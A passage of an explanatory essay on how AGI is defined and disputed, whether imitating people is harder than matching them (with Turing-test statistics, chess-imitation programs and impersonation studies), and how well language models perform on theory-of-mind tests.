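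Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences and that an AGI would be the same thing as a superintelligence. By this definition, if any possible agent could learn to predict people far better than the best human judges do, then every AGI could learn this strongly superhuman theory of mind too, whether or not it ever had to react as a human would.

That argument depends on a very demanding sense of "general", which other critics of the human standard also reject. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that nothing with finite resources could be good at every computable task and that humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet he plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. People consider him good only because they compare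 him with other people. Similarly, humans feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. They emphasize how quickly a system learns something new. They consider mimicking humans far too limited a goal for AI, so their proposal gives no special weight to passing as human. But understanding people is important by most standards, so a system that meets their definition would have to be able to learn to do it better than humans do. This is a higher bar for understanding people than human-level performance, even though the definition requires less skill at imitating them.

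Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, with their limited time, memory and attention, can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides may be right, because they use "general" differently. People call a hospital general even though it treats only humans. Chollet was explicit about a similar limit, describing human intelligence as general only relative to the tasks within human experience. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. It would be one if "general" always meant "unlimited", but people seldom use the word that way.

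Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet had already noted that this average gives equal weight to all problems, including countless ones that are pure noise. The problems in our universe are a special selection, so one method can be better than its rivals at nearly all of them. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but no definition in the table requires such a machine.

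Majumdar raises a different objection, that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in upbringing, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way to add up abilities. On this view, calling a machine human-level makes a social comparison rather than stating a mathematical property. This seems right about the phrase on its own, but it is less of a problem for definitions that name their comparison group, as Burnell and colleagues do with their sample of adults who finished secondary school. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, the measure and the resources. A definition that specifies all three meets the objection, although others may disagree with the choices.

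The choice matters because some definitions exclude nearly everyone. If scores in the ten faculties had the correlation of 0.5 assumed in the previous section, about one adult in 100,000 would be in the top 1 per cent for all of them. Nobody is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. Critics of such definitions, many of them writing in online forums, complain that people present AGI as a human milestone, then call it distant because machines have not reached a standard that humans don't reach either. They argue that if people are the standard examples of general intelligence, a definition that most people fail is flawed.

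Defenders of high bars reply that the achievements which made AGI seem important, such as new science and technology, come from people with unusual abilities. A machine that matched the median adult would not do most of what writers have hoped or feared AGI would do. Comparing a machine with specialists also makes practical sense, because an employer choosing between Ledger and an accountant does not care how well the average adult would do the accounts.

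One compromise is to compare the machine with a median person who has trained at the task for a month. This works well for chess, since many people have never learned the rules but could play passably after a few weeks. A month of training makes less difference to reading people, which adults have practiced for decades. The median adult without extra training is therefore a fairly natural standard for social understanding, though a poor one for chess, and a definition can use different standards for the two.

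### Claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their standard, which Ledger would pass easily, required enough breadth and depth of ability, judged against ordinary people, but not perfection. Goldfeder and colleagues mention their claim as a sign of how confused the term has become. They add that language alone is not sufficient for intelligence, and cite a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

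Aguilera Briones examined how much such disagreements depend on the definition. He took the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five kinds of definition and one sceptical position.

| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Levels of capability | Not supported |
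| Psychological test profile | Not supported |
| Efficiency in learning skills | Not supported |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that machines replace workers |
| Scepticism about the term itself | Refuses to give a yes or no |

The claim compares AI with an impressive group, well-educated adults, but the word "many" makes the test lenient. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison group but require full marks in every domain, so their definition gives the opposite answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems might change some of the verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

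A narrower dispute in September 2026 concerned ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, based it on his idea of testing how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent when the collection appeared in March. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its announcement of the model, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

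The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two scores, each from a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparison with other models. The Next Web (2026) agreed in an article entitled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

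Burnell and colleagues considered this problem before Astra existed. They favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use the whole system and its parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. On their approach, the 99.9 per cent is a valid result for Astra with that harness, but it does not show how the model would do with another.

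The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was an AGI, even with the higher score. This fits the standard Chollet described in December 2024, after an earlier OpenAI model did well on the first version of the test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a much higher bar than any one set of games, and it might even exclude Ledger, since seeming human for two hours is very easy for people. The games contain no conversation, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of whether Astra could tell that Ruth was upset.

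The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also denied that Astra was an AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). In 2022 he had defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Two of the five tests he proposed that year were understanding a film and understanding a novel. Both require ordinary theory of mind, because understanding a story includes being able to tell what its characters want. Another test was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which Ledger would fail because it has no hands. Morris and colleagues doubted that passing all five tests would be enough for AGI.

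People also move the bar after machines reach it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that we do this to keep humans distinct from machines, for example by reclassifying chess as mere calculation. That is probably true in some cases, but people can also learn from a machine's success that a test was worse than they thought. Chess seemed to require planning and judgement because humans use both to play it, but a program was able to win without much of either.

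OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer expects AGI to arrive at a clear moment. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he said in 2024 that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. Yet under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft would keep certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts verified the declaration. Using only the Charter's wording, the panel would first have had to decide which humans OpenAI's system was supposed to outperform.

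## Whether imitating people is harder than matching them

Ledger, the imaginary accounting system, does nearly all office work at least as well as the median person but cannot pass for a person. Real machines might also match people at tasks before they can imitate them, depending on how hard each is. The difficulty of imitation depends on who checks it and for how long.

### What the best possible judge could detect

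Suppose a judge exchanges messages with one witness, who is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and then says which it was. Let P(x) be the probability that a conversation with a person produces the transcript x, and Q(x) the probability that a conversation with the machine does. The judge can do no better than to name whichever of the two was more likely to produce the transcript in front of her. She will then be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance:

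TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over every possible transcript x.

If the machine produces each transcript as often as the person does, TV is 0 and the judge can only guess. If they have no transcripts in common, TV is 1 and she is always right. In a conversation short enough to work out, the judge tells Tom's joke and notes the reaction.

| Reaction | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Laughs politely | 0.6 | 0.8 |
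| Says nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Objects | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0), or 0.2, so the best judge is right 60 per cent of the time. She answers "machine" after a laugh and "person" after silence. After an objection she can only guess, because it is equally likely in either case.

Nobody can add up all the possible transcripts of a longer conversation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to work with:

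KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

For each conversation with a person, we can calculate how many times more probable the transcript was from a person than from the machine. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats. For the joke, it is about 0.16 nats. In GPT training, it is the part of the average penalty that a model could still eliminate by assigning exactly the right probabilities.

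KL adds up message by message. According to the chain rule, the KL of a whole conversation is the sum of the average KL of each message, given everything that came before it. The judge's own messages add nothing, because she responds to the same conversation in the same way whoever the witness is. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose the machine's developers want even the best judge to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. That allows a total variation distance of up to 0.4, which a total KL divergence of at most 0.32 nats guarantees. If each of the machine's messages is off by 0.01 nats, it can send 32 messages within that limit. To send 500, it has to keep the error in each message to 0.00064 nats, about a sixteenth as much.

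Meeting this limit is sufficient but not necessary. If people write a certain sentence once in a million conversations and the machine never writes it, KL is infinite, but this gives the judge almost no help. The limit is also slightly stricter than it needs to be in ordinary cases. If each message gives a small, independent clue worth 0.01 nats, the best judge is right about 66 per cent of the time after 32 messages, not 70. After 500 such messages, however, she is right about 94 per cent of the time, so an imperfection too small to matter in a short chat would expose the machine over a long friendship.

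In the test Turing described, the judge questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Being able to compare them makes this easier. If the two conversations are independent, the best judge is right between (1 + TV)/2 and 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 of the time. With a TV of 0.4, that is between 70 and 82 per cent.

The best possible judge is an idealised one who knows exactly how often people and the machine say any given thing. If a machine played the same shy teenager in every conversation, this judge would recognise it, because very few people talk like that. A judge who had never met the machine would see a plausible teenager. So generic imitation is enough to fool a newcomer, but only population imitation will fool a judge who knows the machine well.

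### The robot that should always fail

A machine that cannot imitate people perfectly can only offer its closest imitation, which may be useless. In Paul Christiano's example, from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person shows a robot how to stack some blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them, which the person never takes. Christiano pointed out that by many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

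A robot that always fails does the same as the person in 5 per cent of trials. One that fails as often as the person but otherwise stacks slowly does the same in only 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or one trial in 400. Constant failure scores even better on KL if one averages over the robot's behaviour instead of the person's, because KL is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, for the robot that always fails and infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly.

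Total variation distance (TV) is less decisive than Christiano's wording suggests. It is 0.95 for every robot that fails at least 5 per cent of the time, so a judge who knows the robot will be right 97.5 per cent of the time, however often the robot succeeds within that range. Even on this measure, the robot still gains nothing by stacking the blocks.

The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. This worried Christiano because an AI system that copies its user seems safe, as it would never do anything the user wouldn't, but an imperfect copy might. He thought the sensible response was to reward the system for good results, or for a high score from somebody who rates its imitation.

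The robot stacks the blocks as well as the person does, and only its speed distinguishes it from a person. Here imitation is clearly harder than matching. But the example also shows that a very incapable machine can imitate a person closely. Similarly, a chatbot that tells unconvincing stories about its childhood might seem more human if it answered every question with "not much, you?"

### Five minutes with a stranger

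Early chatbots based on language models were easy to identify in a side-by-side test. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges who questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo through a mobile app identified the machine every time. The judges were helped by the model's knowledge of chemistry and physics jargon and by its statements that it could not discuss politics. Judges did worse when they had only one conversation partner and less time. Daniel Jannai and colleagues ran an online game in 2023 in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players who were talking to a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

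The best-known experiment is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which was the person. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, 284 participants played eight rounds each. Some were students at the University of California San Diego, and others were recruited online and paid. The table gives the percentage of the 1,023 games in which the judge took the machine for the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 percent.

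| System | With persona prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73 | 36 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56 | 38 |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | – | 23 |
| GPT-4o | – | 21 |

The persona prompt, which tells the model to play a particular kind of person with a particular way of writing, doubled GPT-4.5's score. The model's knowledge of people was the same with and without the prompt, so a low score can hide a good deal of ability. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean more ability, since ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

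In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. If so, some of the theory of mind came from the researchers, who guessed what judges expect of a person and wrote a prompt for GPT-4.5 to act on.

A score of 73 per cent is in one sense too high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that, by the test's logic, a machine should never score above 50 per cent, because judges would choose a perfect copy half the time. Reversing all the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 would have given the right answer in 73 per cent of games. The judges could therefore distinguish GPT-4.5 from people to some extent, but usually mistook which was which. If the two conversations in each game were independent, the total variation distance (TV) must have been at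 least 0.27. LLaMa's 56 per cent is closer to what a perfect copy would score, though this result applies only to these judges.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that judges took three suitably prompted systems for the human at least 50 per cent of the time. They also ran a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, and UC San Diego describes the models as passing at both lengths. This is a little surprising, since by the chain rule a judge gains evidence with every message, but ordinary judges may not add up small clues. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real online discussions with simulated ones. They picked the real one 56 per cent of the time when the other came from Llama 3 70B and 66 per cent when it came from GPT-4o. The length of the discussion made no significant difference.

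Judges with more expertise would probably be better at telling machines from people. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, only a variety of similar tests. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person has no reason to be suspicious, and aggressive probing by an expert. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* recommends longer conversations, experienced judges and access to the Internet, and reports that a standard language model that could pass a simple test failed a more demanding one. A two-hour test by hostile experts, as in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, would be harder still.

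Speech also seems to be harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues correctly judged whether a machine was taking part 72.8 per cent of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45.3 per cent, partly because several classified nearly everything as human.

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in early 2025, but this showed little about its general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-5, which OpenAI released several months later, no points for long-term memory storage. A year after GPT-4.5 passed, even the best AI system failed almost completely at the games of ARC-AGI-3. Bergen now thinks the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and he and Jones question how well it measures intelligence.

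That counts against the version of the first position in which reacting like a human is among the last abilities to arrive. In brief text conversations with strangers, that ability arrived before some ordinary ones, such as remembering a grocery list.

### Judges who know what to look for

When judges cannot tell a machine from a person, either there is no noticeable difference or the judges have missed it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations with a test called Strange Stories. People and GPT models read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, then explained in writing what a character was thinking. The researchers kept only correct answers and paired each machine's answer with a person's. They then showed one pair to each of more than 3,800 people and asked which was which.

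A simple statistical model using twelve features of the answers, such as length, typos and punctuation, identified their source 98.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5. People did far worse. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 when asked to find GPT-4's answer and 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's. When asked to find the human answer instead, they scored 1.10 and 0.27.

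People went wrong partly because many still assumed that the longer answer was the machine's. GPT-4 had written longer answers than humans did, but GPT-5 did not. Judges who frequently used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answer and paid more attention to punctuation and typos. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge.

All the answers in this experiment were correct, so the machines had matched people at understanding the stories, but their answers were detectable because they were too tidy. Nobody had told the machines to imitate people, and with a suitable prompt they might have been much harder to detect. A single written answer also gives a judge less evidence than a conversation. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can understand a character as well as people do without writing about him as people would.

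Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, did ask for imitation. They had nine freely available language models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, and trained a classifier to tell the results from human replies. When the models had only a description of the user to go on, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried several improvements:

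- Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points.
- Adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Training the model further on users' replies helped some models and made others easier to detect.
- Generating twenty replies and keeping the one that looked most human usually lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

After all this, the classifier was still right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 75 per cent means that the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.5 for a single reply, and a judge who could read several replies would do better. Tone was especially hard to get right, as the machines' replies differed from people's in toxicity and in how they expressed emotion.

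Replies that sounded more human were also less likely to mean the same thing as the user's real reply. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the median similarity on Reddit fell from 0.25 to 0.20 as the models became harder to detect. The most human-sounding of twenty candidates was also the closest in meaning to the real reply in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent if picked at random.

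Turing's imitation of the differential analyser involved the same trade-off between reproducing the spread of answers and matching a particular one. Pagan and colleagues' findings may not hold for the best current systems, since most of the models they tested had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. But the one much larger model in the study, with 70 billion, was not noticeably more human-like. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than the versions without that training, which suggests that making a model more useful can make it less like a person.

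### Chess players and chess engines

It is hard to say whether a machine has matched people at conversation, because nobody agrees on how to score a conversation. But in chess, researchers can measure both how well a machine plays and how often it chooses the same move a human did.

Machines became better than people at chess long before they could play like them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, dates parity with the best human player to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson presented Maia, the first program that was good at predicting ordinary players' moves. They trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess. Each version learned from players in a narrow band of ratings, and the bands ranged from around 1100 (a casual player) to around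 1900 (a strong amateur).

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a very strong engine | Up to about 41% |
| Leela, another very strong engine | Up to about 46% |
| Maia (2020) | About 46% to 52% |
| Allie (2024) | About 56% |

Stockfish and Leela predict a person's move correctly only when the person plays the move the engine would choose, so they don't help predict which mistake a person will make. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead made it weaker, but it still didn't play like a weak human because it made different mistakes. Maia predicted moves best for players rated close to those it had learned from, so it had learned which mistakes are typical of each level.

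Maia is a mediocre player by machine standards. It chooses moves without searching ahead and would lose badly to Deep Blue. Chess therefore supports only half of the first position, because human-like play came 23 years after superhuman play but did not require it. Imitation was also less difficult than that gap suggests. For most of that time, few researchers were trying to predict amateurs' moves, and they lacked both Lichess's large public collection of games and the neural networks that Maia is built on.

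Even Allie gets nearly half the moves wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a player who reaches the same position twice may well choose a different move. If a player picks one move 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the best possible predictor is right 60 per cent of the time.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues later adapted Maia to individual players who had thousands of recorded games. This improved its predictions of those players' moves by only about four or five percentage points. Yet in related work from 2021, they built a system that could pick one player out of thousands with 98 per cent accuracy after seeing 100 of that player's games. Individual style can be easy to recognise even when it helps little with prediction, because a hundred games contain several thousand moves. Each move may carry very little information about who made it, but by the chain rule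 that information adds up. An imitator might therefore fool an opponent over a few games and still be detected by someone with a large database of games.

### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

Cunningham describes five ways an imitator can play better than the people it learns from. The simplest is to average out their mistakes.

Suppose four colleagues guess how upset Ruth is on a scale from 0 to 100, and their guesses are 40, 60, 80 and 100. Ruth would say 70. The colleagues are wrong by 20 points on average, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. A machine that has learned to give the average answer beats all four of them, even though it has no insight into Ruth that they lack. This works only when some guesses are too high and others too low. If Ruth laughed and all four colleagues took the laugh at face value, each guessing 30 points too low, the average would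 also be 30 points too low.

Cunningham's other four ways go beyond averaging:

- A machine can answer each question like the people who write most about that subject, so that it sounds like a specialist in everything.
- It can combine what different people know and answer questions that none of them could.
- It may notice patterns in people's observations that they missed, because it starts from different assumptions.
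- It may learn from people's judgements what they know but cannot put into words.

The weakest sense of "superhuman" is then making smaller errors than people do on average. A stronger sense is making smaller errors than the best person, and the strongest is beating whoever knows most about each question. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily achieve the first two by averaging and combining expertise. The third would require one of the last three methods on the list, and he found no clear example.

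*Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them*, by Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested averaging in chess. They trained a model only on games between players rated 1000 or below. It played at around 1500 when they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how closely the model sticks to its most likely moves. At temperature τ, the model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

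In a position where half of the players find the good move and 10 per cent choose each of five bad ones, the model at a temperature of 1 copies this spread and plays the good move half the time. At 0.5 it squares the probabilities, giving 0.25 for the good move and 0.01 for each bad one. These add up to 0.30, so it plays the good move 0.25/0.30 of the time, or 83 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100 per cent. The effect is like letting a crowd of weak players vote on each move. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on players rated up to 1500, lowering the temperature did not make it stronger than those players. They attributed this to the lack of variety in the games, which left less to gain from a vote.

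The model that always plays the good move is stronger than the players it learned from, but it is a worse imitation of them. A player who finds the good move half the time has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it in twelve such positions in a row. Maia is also stronger than the players it was meant to resemble if it always plays the most likely move.

A machine that learns from people can become more capable and less human at the same time. Yudkowsky argued that predicting people can take more ability than they have. Averaging might also let a predictor surpass them, but this is less impressive because it requires no deep understanding of anyone.

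However, averaging does not help a machine react as a human would. Cunningham notes that on some tasks, people's answers define what counts as correct. A sentence, for example, means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean. Tom's joke has a best reply only if the person replying has a goal. Otherwise, there are only the different ways people react, and a machine that always gave the most typical reaction would be more predictable than a person.

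### What each kind of imitation takes

Imitating a generic person turned out to be easier than matching people in every ability. By 2025 a language model with a good prompt could do the former in text for at least five minutes, though models of that generation still lacked abilities that every office worker has. It did not need strongly superhuman theory of mind, or even to work out for itself what judges would find convincing. Experts with several hours might still be able to identify today's systems as machines, but a system that passed their test would only show that it can avoid mistakes no human makes.

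Imitating a population is harder than matching people, at least if the judge can study the machine's output in bulk. The machine has to reproduce people's mistakes, rudeness and bad punctuation in the right proportions, and the permitted error per message shrinks as the conversation gets longer. Pagan and colleagues found that their models fell far short of this even in single replies. An individual person could not do it either, so a machine that succeeded would be superhuman at this one skill. It would not necessarily be superhuman in general, or good at understanding any particular person. Maia, for example, comes fairly close to reproducing the spread of moves people make at each level of chess, but it can only play chess.

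How hard it is to imitate a specific person depends heavily on how strict the test is. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) first tested human impersonators, using ten groups of three friends. In each group, one friend chatted for up to ten minutes with the other two, one of whom was pretending to be the other, and had to say which was genuine. The topic was fixed, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade giveaway questions such as what somebody got for their birthday.

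The friends guessed right in 17 of 30 rounds, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Knowing each other well helped the impostor as well as the judge. The judges were wrong every time in the closest group and right every time in the two next closest.

The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and had access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats. He had sent 39 per cent of them. It also had the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. For each reply, it looked up the fifty most relevant excerpts from his old conversations. It waited and typed at human speed.

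The judges, who were the author's friends and colleagues, preferred the system to a friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the author himself to the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With so few rounds, the second result is compatible both with judges who can only guess and with judges who would be right four times out of five. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate study, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Current methods failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

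Ordinary people can thus impersonate a friend for ten minutes, on a subject neither of them has discussed before, about half the time. This takes only ordinary theory of mind, and a machine with a large archive may not need even that. The first position is right only about a much stricter test, which no human impostor could be expected to pass. In that test, a machine that is not a copy of the person's brain has to keep up the imitation for months among people who know the person well and can ask about anything.

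## How well AI systems understand and predict people

No published experiment shows that an AI system has the strongly superhuman theory of mind it would need to impersonate Ruth for months among her closest friends. But language models match or outscore ordinary people on many written tests, and researchers have argued since 2023 about what those scores mean.

### Early tests and what went wrong with them

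*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used stories much like the one about Sally's chocolate. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and another about what she tells a friend she has found.

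Soon after Kosinski first published his results, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one version he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. The model seemed to match the story to a familiar type and give the usual ending. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more charitable interpretation, that many such errors come from ignorance of the physical world, since a system that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The error still matters, because anyone who cannot tell what Sam sees will also be wrong about what she believes.

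Kosinski later made his test stricter. For each of 40 tasks, he added stories in which Sam looks inside, the label is correct or a cousin tells her the truth, and he swapped popcorn and chocolate in all of them. To solve one task, a model had to complete 16 sentences correctly. Someone guessing between two answers each time would do that once in 65,536 attempts on average. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. Kosinski compared GPT-4's result with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies, although those children had taken other versions of the test.

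In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared three language models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 could tell that the remark was hurtful but was too cautious to judge whether the speaker had known, because this was not stated in the story. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it nearly always chose correctly. Llama 2 did better than people on this test and, as Cuzzolin notes, on no other. Follow-up questions suggested that it did well because it was biased towards answering that the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story implied.

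Winnie Street and colleagues tested longer chains of belief. "Tom thinks that Ruth knows that the auditors are coming" has two levels, and their hardest questions had six. GPT-4 outperformed adults on these, answering 93 per cent correctly compared with 82 per cent. But people find six levels difficult mainly because they lose track, and few everyday conversations require that many.

Other researchers searched for stories that models would get wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a program called ExploreToM found stories on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. French and Labiouse's interrogator used a similar approach, keeping only the questions that a machine had failed. Such a search shows that a model has weaknesses, but not how often they would matter in an ordinary conversation.

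### Answering a question about a mind and acting on the answer

The question about Mary and the can of mouldy Pringles comes from SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked three questions about each story. For Mary's, these were whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 95 per cent of the questions about what a character knows, about half of those about what the character will do, and about 15 per cent of those about whether an action was reasonable.

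Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely available model. It correctly identified what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time and judged that behaviour correctly 26.2 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A score of 29 per cent therefore suggests a systematic mistake. The model presumably predicts that Mary will report the mould because there is mould, much as a three-year-old says that Sally will look in the box.

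Saxena and colleagues tested whether the model lacked the necessary ability or just failed to use it. Reminding it of the character's mental state before asking what she would do raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. When they also trained it briefly on another question about the same story, accuracy rose to 69.7 per cent. Showing it an answered question instead of training it gave 66.0 per cent accuracy at predicting behaviour but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour to 14.0 per cent. The model therefore failed partly because it did not use what it could already work out. But the help did not carry over from one kind of question to another, and a model that needs reminding that Mary can't see into the can does not seem very perceptive by the standards we apply to colleagues.

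Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. In people the two usually go together. If Tom knows that a client always pays late, we can expect him to send the invoice early without testing this separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume a language model that predicts others will also adapt to them.

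To demonstrate it, they had models play 100 rounds of rock paper scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured each player's regret, which is how many points it fell short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (best possible reward − actual reward), summed over all T rounds.

Always winning gives a regret of 0, while choosing at random gives about 1. Each model was also asked to predict its opponent's moves, and its regret was recalculated as if it had acted on those predictions.

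| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted correctly that the opponent would play rock, but its play was no better than about chance. A later model, Llama-3 70B, did worse than the simple program even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted badly when asked. However, it played badly against an opponent whose moves depended on its own.

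An opponent that always plays rock hardly has a mind to understand, so the experiment provides little evidence about theory of mind in the usual sense. It does show that a model's answers to questions about someone can poorly predict how it will treat them, and the error can go in either direction.

A newer experiment required more understanding. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) in effect gave models Anne's role in the story about Sally. The model had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to make a character believe something, rather than just say what she believed. To give Sally her false belief, for example, it had to send her out of the room before moving the chocolate. Harder tasks required making one character believe something false about another's belief, or achieving three goals at once. The researchers also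 wrote an ordinary question-and-answer version of each task.

Their results for tasks that involved false beliefs give these success rates, in per cent.

| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | Under 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
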